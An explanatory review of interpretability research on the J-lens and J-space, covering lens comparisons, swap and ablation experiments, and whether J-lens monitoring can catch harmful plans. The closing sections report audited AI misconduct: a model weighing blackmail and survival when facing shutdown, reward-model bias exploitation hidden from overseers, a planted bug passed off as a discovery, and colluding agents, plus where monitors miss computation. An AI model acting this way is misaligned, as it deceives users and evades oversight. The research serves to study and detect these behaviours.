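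The bands also depend on the lens. *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* compares layers of the open model Qwen3.6-27B in the same way and finds four or five bands with the J-lens, but only two or three with a modified version. Some researchers have applied Anthropic's boundaries to other models. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), for example, maps 38–92% of depth onto layers 24 to 58 of a model with 63 lens layers. This is a reasonable starting point, but Anthropic's researchers found more gradual transitions in some models.

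### Inputs halfway between two countries

To check whether layer 38 marks a change in the model and not just in the lens, Anthropic's researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 ambiguous inputs. They replaced the embedding of a country's name (its vector before the first layer) with a blend of two countries' embeddings,

(1 − α)·e_B + α·e_A

in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". They used 16 pairs of countries and 40 sentences, and varied α from 0 to 1.

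At each layer, they measured where the blended activation lay on the line between the activations for the two unblended countries:

s = (h_α − h₀)·(h₁ − h₀) / ‖h₁ − h₀‖²

The score s is 0 for pure B and 1 for pure A, and it doesn't use a lens. In early layers, s rises smoothly and roughly in proportion to α, so a blend with 30% of country A gives s near 0.3. From about layer 38, s stays near 0 until α reaches a threshold and then jumps to near 1, so the activation almost always represents one country or the other.

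This is good evidence that something in the model changes at about layer 38. But settling on one reading of an input is different from having content that the model could express. Before layer 38, the activation tracks the blend closely, so it must contain information about both countries. When the input is a single country, the J-lens lists its name after only a few layers.

Two features of the design also limit what we can conclude about ordinary prompts. Blended embeddings never occur in normal use, and a model may need more depth to resolve a blend than to represent an ordinary word. The researchers also read each country at its own position, where the name is the input, so the experiment doesn't show when a concept the model has to infer, such as Mars, first appears.

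### Clearer readouts from the same layers

*R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* reports that, in several open models, the R-lens produces relevant words at early layers where the J-lens produces noise, so those layers contain information that the J-lens misses. The R-lens is a J-lens with a different rule for calculating effects through normalisation and MLP layers.

The R-lens addresses a mismatch in the J-lens, which applies a derivative to a whole activation even though a derivative measures the effect of a small change. For example, a normalisation step that rescales every vector to length 1 turns (3, 4), which has length 5, into (0.6, 0.8). Making (3, 4) slightly longer doesn't change the result, so the derivative in that direction is zero, and applying it to (3, 4) gives (0, 0). The R-lens treats the length as a fixed number, so normalisation becomes division by 5 and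 gives the correct (0.6, 0.8).

A similar problem arises when a neuron multiplies two numbers, g and u. The derivative of the product is u with respect to g and g with respect to u. Multiplying each number by its derivative and adding the results gives 2gu, twice the true product, so the R-lens assigns half of the product to each number.

With these changes, relevant words appeared much earlier:

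- At "sushi", in a question about the capital of the country where sushi originated, the R-lens listed "Japan" at layer 2 and the J-lens at layer 14.
- At "Jordan", in a sentence about Michael Jordan's sport, the R-lens listed "basketball" at layer 4 and the J-lens at layer 20.
- At the misspelt word "aganst", the R-lens put "against" first at layer 4, and the J-lens never listed it.
- At "Verona", the R-lens put "Italy" first at around layer 5, and the J-lens ranked it below 1,000th.

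These are chosen examples, but the R-lens also did better on average across five kinds of prompt. Its advantage grew with model size and was largest for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters. It had no advantage in the smallest model of either architecture the researchers tested.

The researchers also tested whether the models use these early directions. On 30 two-step questions, they removed the direction for the intermediate concept from the first half of the layers, at the second-to-last token of the prompt. In all but two smaller models, removing the R-lens direction reduced accuracy more than removing the J-lens or logit-lens direction. This is better evidence than the readouts alone, although the first half of a model probably includes some workspace layers.

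The researchers conclude that early layers clearly have some verbalizable content. I expect this to hold for content tied to a single word, which is what nearly all their examples show.

The evidence is weaker for the results of multi-step reasoning. The researchers also trained simple classifiers to tell ten famous athletes apart, and the R-lens came closer than the J-lens to the layer where the classifiers succeeded. But a classifier can tell athletes apart by name alone, without any information about their sports.

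Oskin (2026), in *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, studied a 12-layer model built from units designed to be easy to interpret. In the middle layers, decoding accuracy was 0.05 to 0.08 with the logit lens and 0.30 to 0.36 with a learned linear lens (the tuned lens). Given "It was the best of times, it was the", the model predicts "worst". The logit lens shows relevant words only in layers 9 to 11. The tuned lens shows a unit in layer 3 promoting "worst" and one in layer 5 promoting "opposite".

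The early "worst" could be another case of the tuned lens skipping to the answer, but "opposite" is harder to explain that way because it isn't the answer. The comparison is biased toward the tuned lens, though, because Oskin read the logit lens only at the last position and the tuned lens at whichever position gave the most relevant words.

A change of coordinates also explains only part of the noise in Oskin's model. The logit lens matched 38.7% of the MLP units to a recognisable category of words. Counting units that either lens could match raised this to 65.3%, which leaves about 35% unreadable. Units in the same layer seemed to need different transformations, so a lens with one matrix per layer can't suit all of them.

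Under the logit lens, many early-layer SAE features promote unrelated tokens. Lee and colleagues used Query Lens, which also includes a feature's indirect effects through later blocks and can use the feature's encoder to find input tokens that would activate it. This produced coherent word lists for features that the logit lens couldn't interpret. However, a list from the encoder shows what a feature detects, and the model may have no tendency to say those words.

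### Common words and the tuned lens's constant

In early layers, the tuned lens mostly lists common words. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) applied it to four open models in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* At the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, more than 75% of the lens's top words were among the ten most frequent tokens, compared with about a third of the model's final predictions. Almost 80% of these early words differed from the final prediction. Gupta and colleagues conclude that models begin with guesses based on word frequency and refine them as they take in context.

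Another possibility is that these words come from the tuned lens and not from the model. In Anthropic's comparison of lenses, removing the tuned lens's constant b in layers 0 to 33 of Sonnet 4.5 left nearly the same readouts as the logit lens, so its matrix A had almost no effect there. The tuned lens's better predictions in these layers therefore come from b, which is the same for every input. This explanation assumes that the same is true of the open models.

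Gupta and colleagues checked whether the tuned lens was biased towards common words, and they kept their conclusion. In one check, each word's average probability under the lens matched its average probability in the model's output. But a lens that ignored its input would also pass this check, because the fixed set of probabilities that minimises average KL divergence from the model's outputs is the average of those outputs.

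They also argue that a bias from training should affect every layer, since the lenses for all layers have the same training objective, but common words dominate only the early layers. A constant b could also produce this pattern, because later activations contain more information about the next word, so their lenses need b less to predict it.

Their strongest check was to retrain the lens while reducing the influence of "the" on training by a factor of 1,000. "The" was still the second most frequent top word in early layers. A learned constant should have shifted away from "the", so this result counts in favour of their view. Still, none of these checks removes b and examines what is left. A more direct test would be to give the lens activations from unrelated prompts. If the top words stayed the same, they couldn't have come from the activations.

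### What early layers hold

Gupta and colleagues also ran an experiment without a lens. They took the activation at the last position of a prompt about whether a text was positive or negative, and copied it into the same layer of a multiple-choice prompt. When they did this in the early layers of Pythia-6.9B, the model still answered with A, B, C or D, but in later layers it answered "positive" or "negative". So either early activations at the last position contain little information that determines the kind of answer, or later layers replace that information.

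This is compatible with the R-lens finding "Japan" at layer 2, because the two results concern different positions. The model can associate "sushi" with Japan without any context, but the last position has only its own token until attention brings in information from earlier ones. When a readout is noisy, the information is therefore more likely to be actually missing at the end of a prompt than at an informative word in the middle.

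Dictionary methods also find features in early layers, many of them tied to particular tokens, as in the trained models that Heap and colleagues studied. Such features can describe computation that isn't naturally expressed by any word the model might output. Even in the workspace layers of Sonnet 4.5, most SAE features don't align with J-lens directions, and the ones that don't are mainly for syntax and bookkeeping. A model may need to track a word's part of speech or the length of a line without being likely to output "noun" or "46".

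## Automatic computation that bypasses the J-space

Claude Sonnet 4.5 can break lines of text at a fixed width even though the J-lens shows no numbers at any position in the prompt. The model must be keeping some count of the characters, or the breaks would fall in the wrong places. When someone asks how long a line is, Sonnet 4.5 answers correctly, and numbers do appear in the J-lens readout.

Anthropic's paper *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* explains such results by separating a small part of the model's activity, the J-space, from the rest. It argues that the model uses the J-space to report information and reason flexibly with it, while more automatic computation bypasses the J-space. Testing this claim requires an exact definition of the J-space and a definition of "automatic" other than "outside the J-space".

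### Sparse sums of word vectors

The J-space at a given layer contains every activation that equals a sum

a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₖvₖ

where v₁ to vₖ are the J-lens vectors of any k tokens and none of the strengths a₁ to aₖ is negative. The limit k is somewhat arbitrary. Anthropic's researchers usually set it at 25 or lower, because about 25 J-lens vectors are active at once in the workspace layers.

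The J-space isn't a linear subspace, because it doesn't contain every sum and multiple of its members. Suppose the residual stream has two dimensions and the vocabulary has three words, with J-lens vectors (1, 0) for "cat", (0, 1) for "dog" and (−1, −1) for "tax". If k is 1, the J-space consists of three half-lines from the origin. It contains (1, 0) and (0, 1) but not their sum, (1, 1). It also doesn't contain (−1, 0), the negative of the "cat" vector.

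If k is 2, every point in the plane is a nonnegative sum of two of these vectors, so the J-space is the whole plane. Real models also have more J-lens vectors than dimensions. These vectors typically span the entire residual stream, so points lie outside the J-space only because the sum is limited to k vectors with nonnegative coefficients.

The J-space component of an activation is the nearest point in the J-space, and the remainder is the rest of the activation. With k = 1, the activation (3, 1) splits into the J-space component (3, 0), which accounts for 90% of the activation's squared length, and the remainder (0, 1), which is the vector for "dog". A remainder can therefore hold content that the model could put into words, which complicates experiments that compare the two parts.

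### How much activity lies outside the J-space

In the workspace layers, the active J-lens vectors explain at most 10% of activation variance beyond what the same number of random directions would explain. *J-Space* (2026), an explanatory article, cautions that this doesn't mean the J-space takes up 10% of the model's dimensions or holds 10% of its information.

Most SAE features also lie outside the J-space. To classify a feature, Anthropic's researchers passed its direction through the J-lens and measured the excess kurtosis of the resulting word scores. This value is high when a few words score far above the rest. A feature for numerical limits scored 20.9, and its top words were versions of "limit" in more than one language. A feature for the variable in a countdown loop scored 0.3, and its top words had no apparent connection to loops.

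The share of features that passed the researchers' threshold varied by layer and peaked at about 15%. These figures exclude features that mainly promote the next token, which also have high kurtosis. The share depends on the threshold and on the SAE, since a single SAE feature may mix content from inside and outside the J-space.

### Which part of a concept the model uses

To find out which part of a representation affects the model's behaviour, Anthropic's researchers split representations of individual concepts and swapped the parts separately.

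They first tested verbal report by asking Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. When they swapped the J-lens vector for "Soccer" with the one for "Rugby", the model named rugby. They then built a vector for each concept without the J-lens, by recording the activation just before the model answered "Tell me about {concept}" and subtracting the average for 100 other concepts. With k = 16, the J-space component accounted for a median of only 6–7% of the variance in these vectors.

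They also tested two-step reasoning on 90 questions with an unspoken intermediate, such as China. To represent China, they averaged activations over prompts that implied it in different ways and asked different things about it, then subtracted the average across all the intermediates. With k = 25, the J-space component typically accounted for 10–15% of the variance.

| What the researchers swapped | Verbal report: new item reaches the top five outputs | Two-step question: new answer comes first |
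|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| J-space component | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the J-space clamped | 0% | 6% |

The clamping control tests whether the remainder works through the J-space. Replacing China's remainder with France's might cause later layers to compute "France" and write it into the J-space, changing the answer. To block this route, the researchers repeated the swap while holding the relevant J-lens coordinates at their values from an unmodified run. The effect on two-step answers fell from 28% to 6%, so most of the remainder's influence on these answers passes through the J-space.

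The comparison for verbal report favours the J-space component in one respect. The researchers gave every swap the same size, but the J-space component of a typical concept vector is only about a quarter as long as the remainder (√(0.065/0.935) ≈ 0.26). A related experiment suggests that this doesn't explain the result. The researchers injected a concept while the model read the user's message, then asked the model to report any implanted thought. Injecting the remainder produced few correct reports, even at several times the strength.

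We should also expect J-lens vectors to control what the model says, because the lens selects directions for their effect on output. The two-step results are more informative, since the model never has to say the intermediate step. Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long still see a related problem with treating the J-space as one system. A method that looks for influential directions should find directions with wide influence, even if each works through a different mechanism. They raise this problem in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), a collection of responses that Anthropic invited.

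### Continuing in Spanish after a swap to French

To look for computation that bypasses the J-space, Anthropic's researchers kept the information the same and varied what the model had to do with it. They used eight short passages of prose, each in a language that was obvious from the text but never named. For each passage, they set four kinds of task:

- **Explicit report:** name the language.
- **Flexible inference:** use the language to answer another question, such as naming a famous author who wrote in it.
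- **Continuation:** carry on writing the passage.
- **Anomaly detection:** say whether the passage switches languages partway through.

They then swapped the J-lens coordinate for the passage's language with the coordinate for another language at every token of the question. When the passage was in Spanish and the swap was to French, Sonnet 4.5 reported that the language was French. The famous author it named changed from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo, its word for "hello" from "Hola" to "Bonjour", and the pre-euro currency it gave from the peseta to the franc. Across the eight passages, the model's reports and inferences followed the swap on essentially every trial.

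After the swap, Sonnet 4.5 still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. To test anomaly detection, the researchers inserted a French sentence into the Spanish passage. The model still detected it, even though the swap had replaced "Spanish" with "French". The swap had little effect on either task across all eight passages.

The J-lens listed the language's name at similar rates in all four tasks, so the tasks differed in whether the model's output depended on that name. *J-Space* describes this as two routes for using the same fact, only one of which the swap disrupts.

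However, the swap covered only the question tokens. The experiment shows that the continuation doesn't depend on the label "Spanish" at those tokens, but the passage tokens kept their original J-space content, and attention heads might still copy information from there. Swapping the label at every position would be a stronger test. If the model still wrote in Spanish, it would have to be using something other than the label, most likely the Spanish words themselves.

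### Counting characters without listing a number

The researchers ran a similar experiment on eleven passages with lines of a fixed width. Sonnet 4.5 had to continue the passage, state how many characters a line contained, or give the first letter of that number.

In one passage, the model gave the length as 46. When it only had to continue the text, it broke the line at about the right column, but no number appeared among the J-lens's top three words at any position. When it had to state the length, numbers appeared at twenty positions. When it had to give the first letter of the length, it answered "F", for "forty-six", and numbers appeared at even more positions, although it never output one.

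The researchers then swapped the J-lens coordinates for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties, at every position. The stated length changed from 46 to 65, and the first letter changed from "F" to "S". The line break stayed where it was. The other passages showed the same pattern.

The swap's failure to move the line break is weaker evidence of a bypass than it may seem. A swap changes almost nothing when there is little of either concept to exchange, and the J-lens found little sign of any numbers while the model was only continuing the text. Most of the evidence is therefore that the model broke the line correctly while the readout showed no numbers. Researchers could test whether the line-breaking mechanism ever uses the J-space by adding a strong signal for "sixty" and checking whether the lines get longer.

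### Readable but unused, and used but unreadable

The two experiments reveal different ways for a readout to mislead.

| Task | Is the label in the readout? | Does swapping the label change the output? |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language, or infer something from it | Yes | Yes |
| Continue the passage, or detect a change of language | Yes | No |
| Break the line at the right width | No | No |
| State the line length, or its first letter | Yes | Yes |

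When Sonnet 4.5 continues a Spanish passage, the swap shows that the representation read out as "Spanish" isn't what keeps the text in Spanish. A researcher who saw only the readout might conclude that it was. When the model breaks a line, it uses a character count that doesn't appear in the readout, so a researcher might conclude that it wasn't counting. Further swaps along J-lens vectors wouldn't correct this second mistake, because the count is not in the form those vectors describe. The researcher would need evidence from the model's behaviour or from another interpretability method.

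Other properties of text can guide the model without appearing in the readout. When Sonnet 4.5 had to predict the next word of a passage with British spelling, it wrote "colour", but the name of the dialect appeared in the readout at few or no positions. When it had to answer a question about the dialect instead, the name appeared at several positions in the same passage. The researchers found the same pattern for verb tense, parts of speech, register and tone.

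A label can also change while the model's underlying representation of the text stays the same. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 some JavaScript and told it to imagine the code was Python. They measured how strongly the J-lens responded to "python" and used a linear probe to look for signs of Python code in the rest of the activation. The probe was the average difference between activations on Python and JavaScript, with its J-space component removed.

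The instruction raised the J-lens score by several standard deviations but left the probe's score within about one standard deviation of its baseline. Across four such properties, text that had the property moved the probe's score by three to six standard deviations. Conversely, a sentence in the past tense moved the tense probe's score by six standard deviations, while "past" stayed far down the J-lens's list. Probes detect what an activation contains, but they don't show whether the model uses it.

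### Removing J-space content across fourteen tasks

The language and line-width experiments each altered one piece of information. To test the J-space more broadly, Anthropic's researchers removed the activation's component along each of the ten most active J-lens vectors at every position in a range of layers. They kept any vector whose token was among the ten most likely next tokens, so that the ablation wouldn't just stop the model from saying its answer. Light, medium and heavy ablation covered different ranges of layers.

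Heavy ablation reduced accuracy on two-step questions from nearly perfect to nearly zero. On ordinary text, the same kind of ablation changed most next-token predictions much less. The researchers then tested fourteen tasks, using the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 for comparison.

| Effect on Sonnet 4.5 | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Little or none, even under heavy ablation | Multiple-choice knowledge questions (MMLU), odd one out, finding an answer in a passage (SQuAD), judging sentiment, judging whether sentences are grammatical (CoLA) |
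| Falls well below unablated Haiku 4.5 | Caesar ciphers, analogies, summaries, open-ended trivia (TriviaQA), two-step questions, translation, sonnets |
| Depends on whether the model shows its working | Mathematical word problems (GSM8K), with written working and without |

Anthropic's researchers conclude that a model with its J-space suppressed can still parse, classify and extract text, but struggles to infer something abstract and generate text from it. Results on math problems support this, since suppression hurt Sonnet 4.5's performance much less when the model wrote out its steps, probably because it could then read intermediate results from its own text instead of holding them in the J-space.

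But the tasks also differ in the kind of answer they require. In most of the unaffected tasks, the model chooses from a few options or copies words from the prompt, while in the badly affected ones it mostly has to produce its own words. The ablation protects only likely next tokens, so it could remove a word that the model is planning to write a little later. This would damage sonnets and summaries even if writing them involved no flexible reasoning. Researchers could test the effect of answer format by asking the same trivia questions in multiple-choice and open-ended form.

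A task can also survive this ablation even if it depends on the J-space, because the researchers removed only ten vectors at each position and about 25 are typically active. Some of the harm from the ablation may come from general disruption, which a comparison with Haiku 4.5 doesn't measure. *J-Space* calls the ablation's selectivity substantial but not absolute, and notes that stronger ablations, or ablations in later layers, can make the model's text incoherent.

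### Is "automatic" a circular label?

Anthropic's researchers use "automatic" for tasks that don't depend on the J-space, and suggest that this independence could serve as an operational definition of automaticity in language models. Under that definition, the claim that automatic computation bypasses the J-space is true whatever the experiments find. If the model had still been able to translate after the ablation, translation would have counted as automatic.

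The definition could still be useful if researchers could predict which tasks it covers. Anthropic's researchers propose that the J-space is involved when a model has to pass an intermediate result to whichever operation the context calls for. This claim is substantive because someone could use it to sort tasks before running any intervention. But the researchers chose tasks for which the distinction seemed clear, and they acknowledge that they can't yet predict whether an arbitrary task will use the J-space.

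Even familiar tasks can depend on the J-space. "The capital of France is" is probably among the easiest prompts for any large model, and the researchers list one-step factual recall as an example of an automatic task. Yet when they swapped France for China in the J-space, the answer changed to Beijing. Swaps on country facts like this one succeeded in 42 of 48 trials.

Part of the inconsistency may come from using two different tests. A swap puts a rival concept into the J-space, and the rival might override another route to the answer. An ablation only removes the concept, so any other route can still operate. The same task could therefore appear to depend on the J-space in a swap test but not in an ablation test, so a definition of "automatic" has to specify which test it uses.

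Nanda (2026) argues in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* that if many circuits produce and read a concept, it is efficient for them all to use the same direction. If only one circuit reads what another produces, the pair may not use the shared direction. For example, the model needs to know which country a text is about for questions about capitals, languages, currencies and much else, but it needs the length of the current line mainly to decide when to break it. This argument explains the results on countries and line widths better than familiarity does, and it could lead to a better predictor of which computation bypasses the J-space. Researchers could test the argument by counting how many components read a representation before they try to swap it.

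Dehaene and colleagues describe another criterion, which the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache suggested to Anthropic. In humans, some kinds of learning seem to require conscious access only when a delay separates the two things a person has to connect. In the version for Claude, the first word of a sequence determines the last, and the number of unrelated words between them varies. For example, a sequence that starts with "violin" always ends with "river". Preliminary results indicate that ablating the J-space impairs prediction of the last word across longer gaps, but not when the two words are adjacent. This test avoids the circularity because the experimenter sets the length of the gap in advance.

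"Automatic" may also describe individual steps better than whole tasks. Sonnet 4.5 calculates (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 with 21 and 42 as intermediate results, and both appear in the J-space. Replacing "doubled" with "tripled" in the J-space changes the answer from 49 to 70, which is 21 × 3 + 7. But replacing 4 or 17 there has essentially no effect, so the model seems to do the first addition outside the J-space and then use it for the multiplication.

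The effect of removing a J-lens vector also depends on the layer. Anthropic's researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 sentences that implied a concept without naming it, such as one about croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower, and asked it to name either the country or a different one. Removing the J-lens vector for "France" from the early workspace layers left the model able to name France when asked, but made it about five times as likely to say "France" when asked for a different country. Removing the vector from the late workspace layers made "France" less likely under both instructions. Early J-space content therefore seems to help the model avoid a word, while late content seems to help it say the word.

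### Why number swaps failed

The country swaps were part of a larger test of whether one J-lens vector can serve many operations. Anthropic's researchers used countries, months, animals and number words, with four questions for each category and twelve swaps per question. At ordinary strength, the model gave the answer that matched the new concept in 76 of 192 trials, and all 48 number swaps failed. Doubling the strength of the swap raised the number of matching answers to 101.

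Swaps tended to fail when the J-lens signal for the original concept was weak, and number words had the weakest signal of the four categories. The researchers suggest that the model may calculate with small numbers outside any shared workspace, or that it may have a shared representation of each number that doesn't line up with the J-lens vector for the number's token. In the second case, the failures would reflect a limitation of the lens.

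Other experiments rule out the simplest version of the second explanation, in which J-lens vectors for numbers never match what the model uses. Swapping number vectors changed the reported line length, and swapping 21 or 42 changed the arithmetic. In those cases, the model had computed the number. In the 48 failures, the number was already in the prompt, as were the 4 and the 17 whose swaps had no effect. Perhaps the model writes numbers it computes into the J-space but can use numbers from the prompt without doing so. There is little evidence for this, and the 7 in the same sum is a partial exception, since swapping it made the matching answer much more likely, but not the most likely.

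A better test would find a direction for each number without using the J-lens, such as by averaging activations over many prompts. Researchers could then use those directions to swap "four" for "six" in all four kinds of question. If the same swap changed every answer to match "six", the model would have a shared representation of numbers that the J-lens had missed. If each kind of question needed its own directions, that would support the view that the model handles small numbers in separate circuits.

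Butlin and colleagues distinguish the J-space from a hypothetical W-space, the set of representations that actually acts as a workspace. The J-space may approximate only part of the W-space, because the J-lens has one vector per token and many concepts have no single-token name. Any computation that bypasses the J-space could therefore still go through the W-space.

### Replications on open models

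Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, carried out the most thorough independent replication with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia. They fitted a J-lens to the open model Qwen 3.6 27B using 25 prompts. Swaps had a weak but positive effect on verbal reports, and the tests on multilingual prompts and misspelt words replicated. The poetry and arithmetic tests did not replicate, which Nanda thinks could be due to experimental error or a less capable model.

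The results for two-step questions were ambiguous. On Sonnet 4.5, swapping the intermediate concept took effect at a layer about 17% earlier than swapping the answer, which suggests that the model uses the intermediate to find the answer. On Qwen, however, swapping the answer worked better than swapping the intermediate, so changing "France" may have worked only because its vector overlaps with the vector for "Paris". Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy and relied on closely related pairs like this one.

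Nanda's list of replicated experiments doesn't include the language or line-width experiments, or the comparison between J-space components and remainders. There is therefore stronger evidence that J-lens readouts contain relevant concepts in open models than that some computation in those models bypasses the J-space. For example, *J-Space* applied the lens to Gemma 3 4B on a prompt about the animal that spins webs. "Spiders" ranked first in layers 22 to 24 of 34, but a readout can't show whether the model used the concept.

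Testing for a bypass in other models should be fairly easy. Neuronpedia, an online interpretability platform, has J-lenses for more than ten open models, and *jspace lenses* provides downloadable ones for five Gemma and Qwen models. Repeating the language experiment would require one of these lenses, a few passages and a swap. Swapping the label throughout the prompt would also show whether the continuation had been relying on J-space content in the passage.

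## Whether watching the J-space is enough

A model's output may not reveal what it is planning, so researchers would like to monitor its internal activity as well. The J-lens is an attractive tool for this because it costs one matrix multiplication per layer and produces words that a person can read. Monitoring with the J-lens would be enough to catch harmful plans if three premises were true:

1. A harmful plan requires flexible reasoning.
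2. Flexible reasoning uses the J-space.
3. The J-lens shows what is in the J-space, in a form that a monitor can recognise.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* recommends the J-lens as one auditing tool among several, but explicitly declines to claim that monitoring the J-space is sufficient or that every sophisticated plan must appear there. Each premise has some support, but also exceptions that anyone monitoring the J-space would need to worry about.

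### Evidence from audits

Anthropic's researchers applied the J-lens to six scenarios from audits of Claude models. In each, it showed assessments missing from the model's output. In one scenario, Sonnet 4.5 works as an email assistant and learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Before the model wrote anything, the readout included words about leverage and survival. It also included "fake" and "fictional", which suggests that the model represented the scenario as a possible test. The model didn't attempt blackmail in any of 180 trials, but after the researchers ablated the directions for words like "fake", it attempted blackmail in 13.

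The researchers also examined models that others had trained to misbehave. One had learned to exploit known biases in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training, and to hide this. The words "reward" and "bias” appeared in its readouts even on unrelated questions, such as a multiplication problem. They never appeared in a comparison model without this training. The logit lens didn't show them in the trained model, either on unrelated questions or on ones that triggered the behaviour.

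These results are good evidence that the J-lens can reveal strategic thinking that a model doesn't express. They don't show how often it would miss such thinking, because the researchers chose cases where they already had a reason to look. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, Nanda adds that training a model to have a narrow flaw may make it think constantly about the subject of that flaw, which would make the flaw unusually easy to detect. Nanda also suspects that the blackmail ablation worked partly by stopping the model from writing words such as "test", which would have influenced its later reasoning.

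### Harmful habits

A model can do harm without planning to, for example by habitually exaggerating its confidence when it gives medical advice. Some automatic computation, such as breaking lines at the right width, bypasses the J-space, and Anthropic's workspace paper raises the possibility that a harmful behaviour might do the same if training had reinforced it strongly enough.

A defender of J-lens monitoring could reply that the most worrying plans are responses to new circumstances, so a model can't have practised them. The email assistant has to connect an affair with a shutdown, and it's hard to see how a fixed habit could do that. This makes the first premise more plausible for novel schemes than for routine misbehaviour.

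Some evidence also suggests that practice doesn't quickly remove a behaviour from the J-space. The researchers compared four versions of a model that learned to cheat on coding tasks. Words such as "fake" and "secretly" were already common in the J-space readouts after the model had trained on documents describing how to cheat. They became more common after reinforcement learning, in which the model practised cheating, and less common after safety training. But this was a single training process, and a longer one would be needed to find out whether the words eventually fade as the behaviour becomes routine.

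### When a blank readout is informative

Researchers can't yet predict which tasks will use the J-space, so a readout without suspicious words is hard to interpret. The model may not be doing anything suspicious, or it may be doing the relevant computation outside the J-space.

*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) tested whether a model believed a false statement in its prompt or was only playing along. It counted words related to falsity in the J-lens readout and treated a low count as a sign that the model accepted the statement. Inferring belief from the scarcity of these words assumes that disbelief would have produced them.

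Even when a task uses the J-space, the reasoning may happen elsewhere. In *Does the Workspace Do the Work?*, He and Wu (2026) studied small language models whose modules communicate through a built-in workspace. One module has information about who is holding each object, and another has information about where each person is. To answer "Where is the football?", the first module might send the holder's name for the second to look up, or it might send the finished answer for the second to repeat. Cutting the connection ruins the answer either way, so an ablation can't distinguish the two cases.

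He and Wu solved this by inserting a message from a different input. Suppose that in the original input, Jeff is in the room with the football and Bill is in the hospital, while the message comes from an input where Bill has the football in the kitchen. After the swap, a model that doesn't use the message outputs "room", and one that repeats a finished answer outputs "kitchen". A model that combines the message that Bill has the football with its own information about where Bill is outputs "hospital". Two models that differed only in their training data behaved identically under ablation, but the swap showed that one repeated answers and the other combined information.

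He and Wu didn't test the J-space, but the distinction matters for monitoring it. If the J-space contained only finished conclusions, a monitor could see what a model had decided but not why. When Anthropic swapped one country for another in the J-space during two-step questions, the model gave the new country's capital, which it must have looked up after the swap. This suggests that the J-space also contains intermediate steps. The blackmail experiment used only ablation, so it doesn't show whether the same is true of strategic reasoning.

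### Reflection training

If a model's reasoning uses concepts that it is disposed to talk about, then teaching it to talk differently should change how it behaves. Anthropic's researchers tested this prediction on Claude Haiku 4.5. They took partial records of the model working on tasks, added a question asking it to reflect, such as what the most honest thing to do would be, and trained it to answer based on ethical principles. They trained the model only on these answers and never asked it to reflect during testing.

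One test used 100 role-play scenarios in which the model's instructions contained a hidden deceptive aim, such as exaggerating legal risks to win more business. A response scored 1 for promoting the aim, 0.5 for neither promoting nor revealing it, and 0 for refusing and telling the user. In another test, the model had to summarise its work after apparently planting a software bug and presenting it as one it had discovered. Higher scores again meant less honesty.

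The researchers then identified which J-lens vectors for words related to ethics and reflection had become more active, and ablated those vectors in both the trained and untrained models.

| Test | Untrained | Untrained, ablated | Trained | Trained, ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden deceptive aim | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.23 |
| Fabricated bug | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.22 |

Ablation removed nearly all of the improvement on the fabricated bug but only part of it on the deception test, where the trained model's deception rose from 0.05 to 0.23. That increase overstates the role of the listed vectors. The ablation also made the untrained model more deceptive, so some of the increase probably has nothing to do with the training. The gap between the two models shrank from 0.33 to 0.25, so about three-quarters of the benefit on this test survived.

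Anthropic's workspace paper offers two explanations for the remaining improvement. It may depend on J-space content that wasn't on the list of 63 ethics-related words, or on changes that the lens doesn't capture at those layers. The first would be a fairly minor problem for monitoring, because a longer list might fix it. The second would mean that training had greatly changed how honestly the model behaves, and that the J-lens couldn't detect most of this change.

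In a review, Nanda calls the technique very cool but doesn't consider it strong evidence for the workspace theory, since several other views of how language models work could have led researchers to the same experiment.

### Concepts without a word

The J-lens has one vector for each token in the model's vocabulary, so it can show a concept directly only if a single token names it. In the email scenario, it showed "black", and the reader had to guess "blackmail". "Prompt injection", which means text planted to manipulate a model, appears as two separate words. More abstract concepts may be spread over many tokens, none of which stands out.

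The tokenizer decides what counts as a token, and therefore partly determines what a lens can show. Nanda, Blank and Bhatia found an example in Qwen 3.6 27B, whose vocabulary includes single tokens for Chinese phrases such as "what does it mean". These tokens appeared in the J-lens readout when the model processed ambiguous text, including crossword clues and lines of poetry. When they steered the model away from these tokens, it was more likely to miss a pun. Given "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat", the steered model praised the nutritional value of eggs. Nanda suspects that models with mainly English vocabularies represent something similar, but that the J-lens can't show it because they have no single token for it.

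Even among concepts that have names, the lens responds weakly to those whose effect on the output varies with context, according to *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*. It may also work less well on some models than on others. In *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, the logit lens did better than the J-lens at every layer of GPT-2 small and at all but one layer of GPT-2 medium. Because these models are old and small, the result is mainly a reason to test a J-lens on a new model before assuming it works.

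### Words without relations

A list of words doesn't show how the concepts are related. If "user", "assistant" and "deceive" all appear, the model may be planning to deceive the user, or it may suspect that the user is deceiving it.

Anthropic's audits contain an example of this ambiguity. The word "fake" appeared when Sonnet 4.5 suspected that the blackmail scenario wasn't real, when Opus 4.5 recognised fabricated search results, and when Opus 4.6 was about to present a bug it had planted as a genuine discovery. Only the last is misconduct. The researchers could tell the cases apart because they read the full transcripts, but an automatic monitor that searched for "fake" would flag all three.

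In *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space*, Molinari and Bettineschi (2026) measured how often this kind of search raises a false alarm. They had copies of DeepSeek-V4-Flash work in groups of four and privately instructed two agents in each group to collude against the group's task. Just before replying, 86 of 100 colluding agents had at least one word related to misrepresentation, concealment or remorse in their J-lens readout, as did 33 of 100 agents given honest instructions in the same situations.

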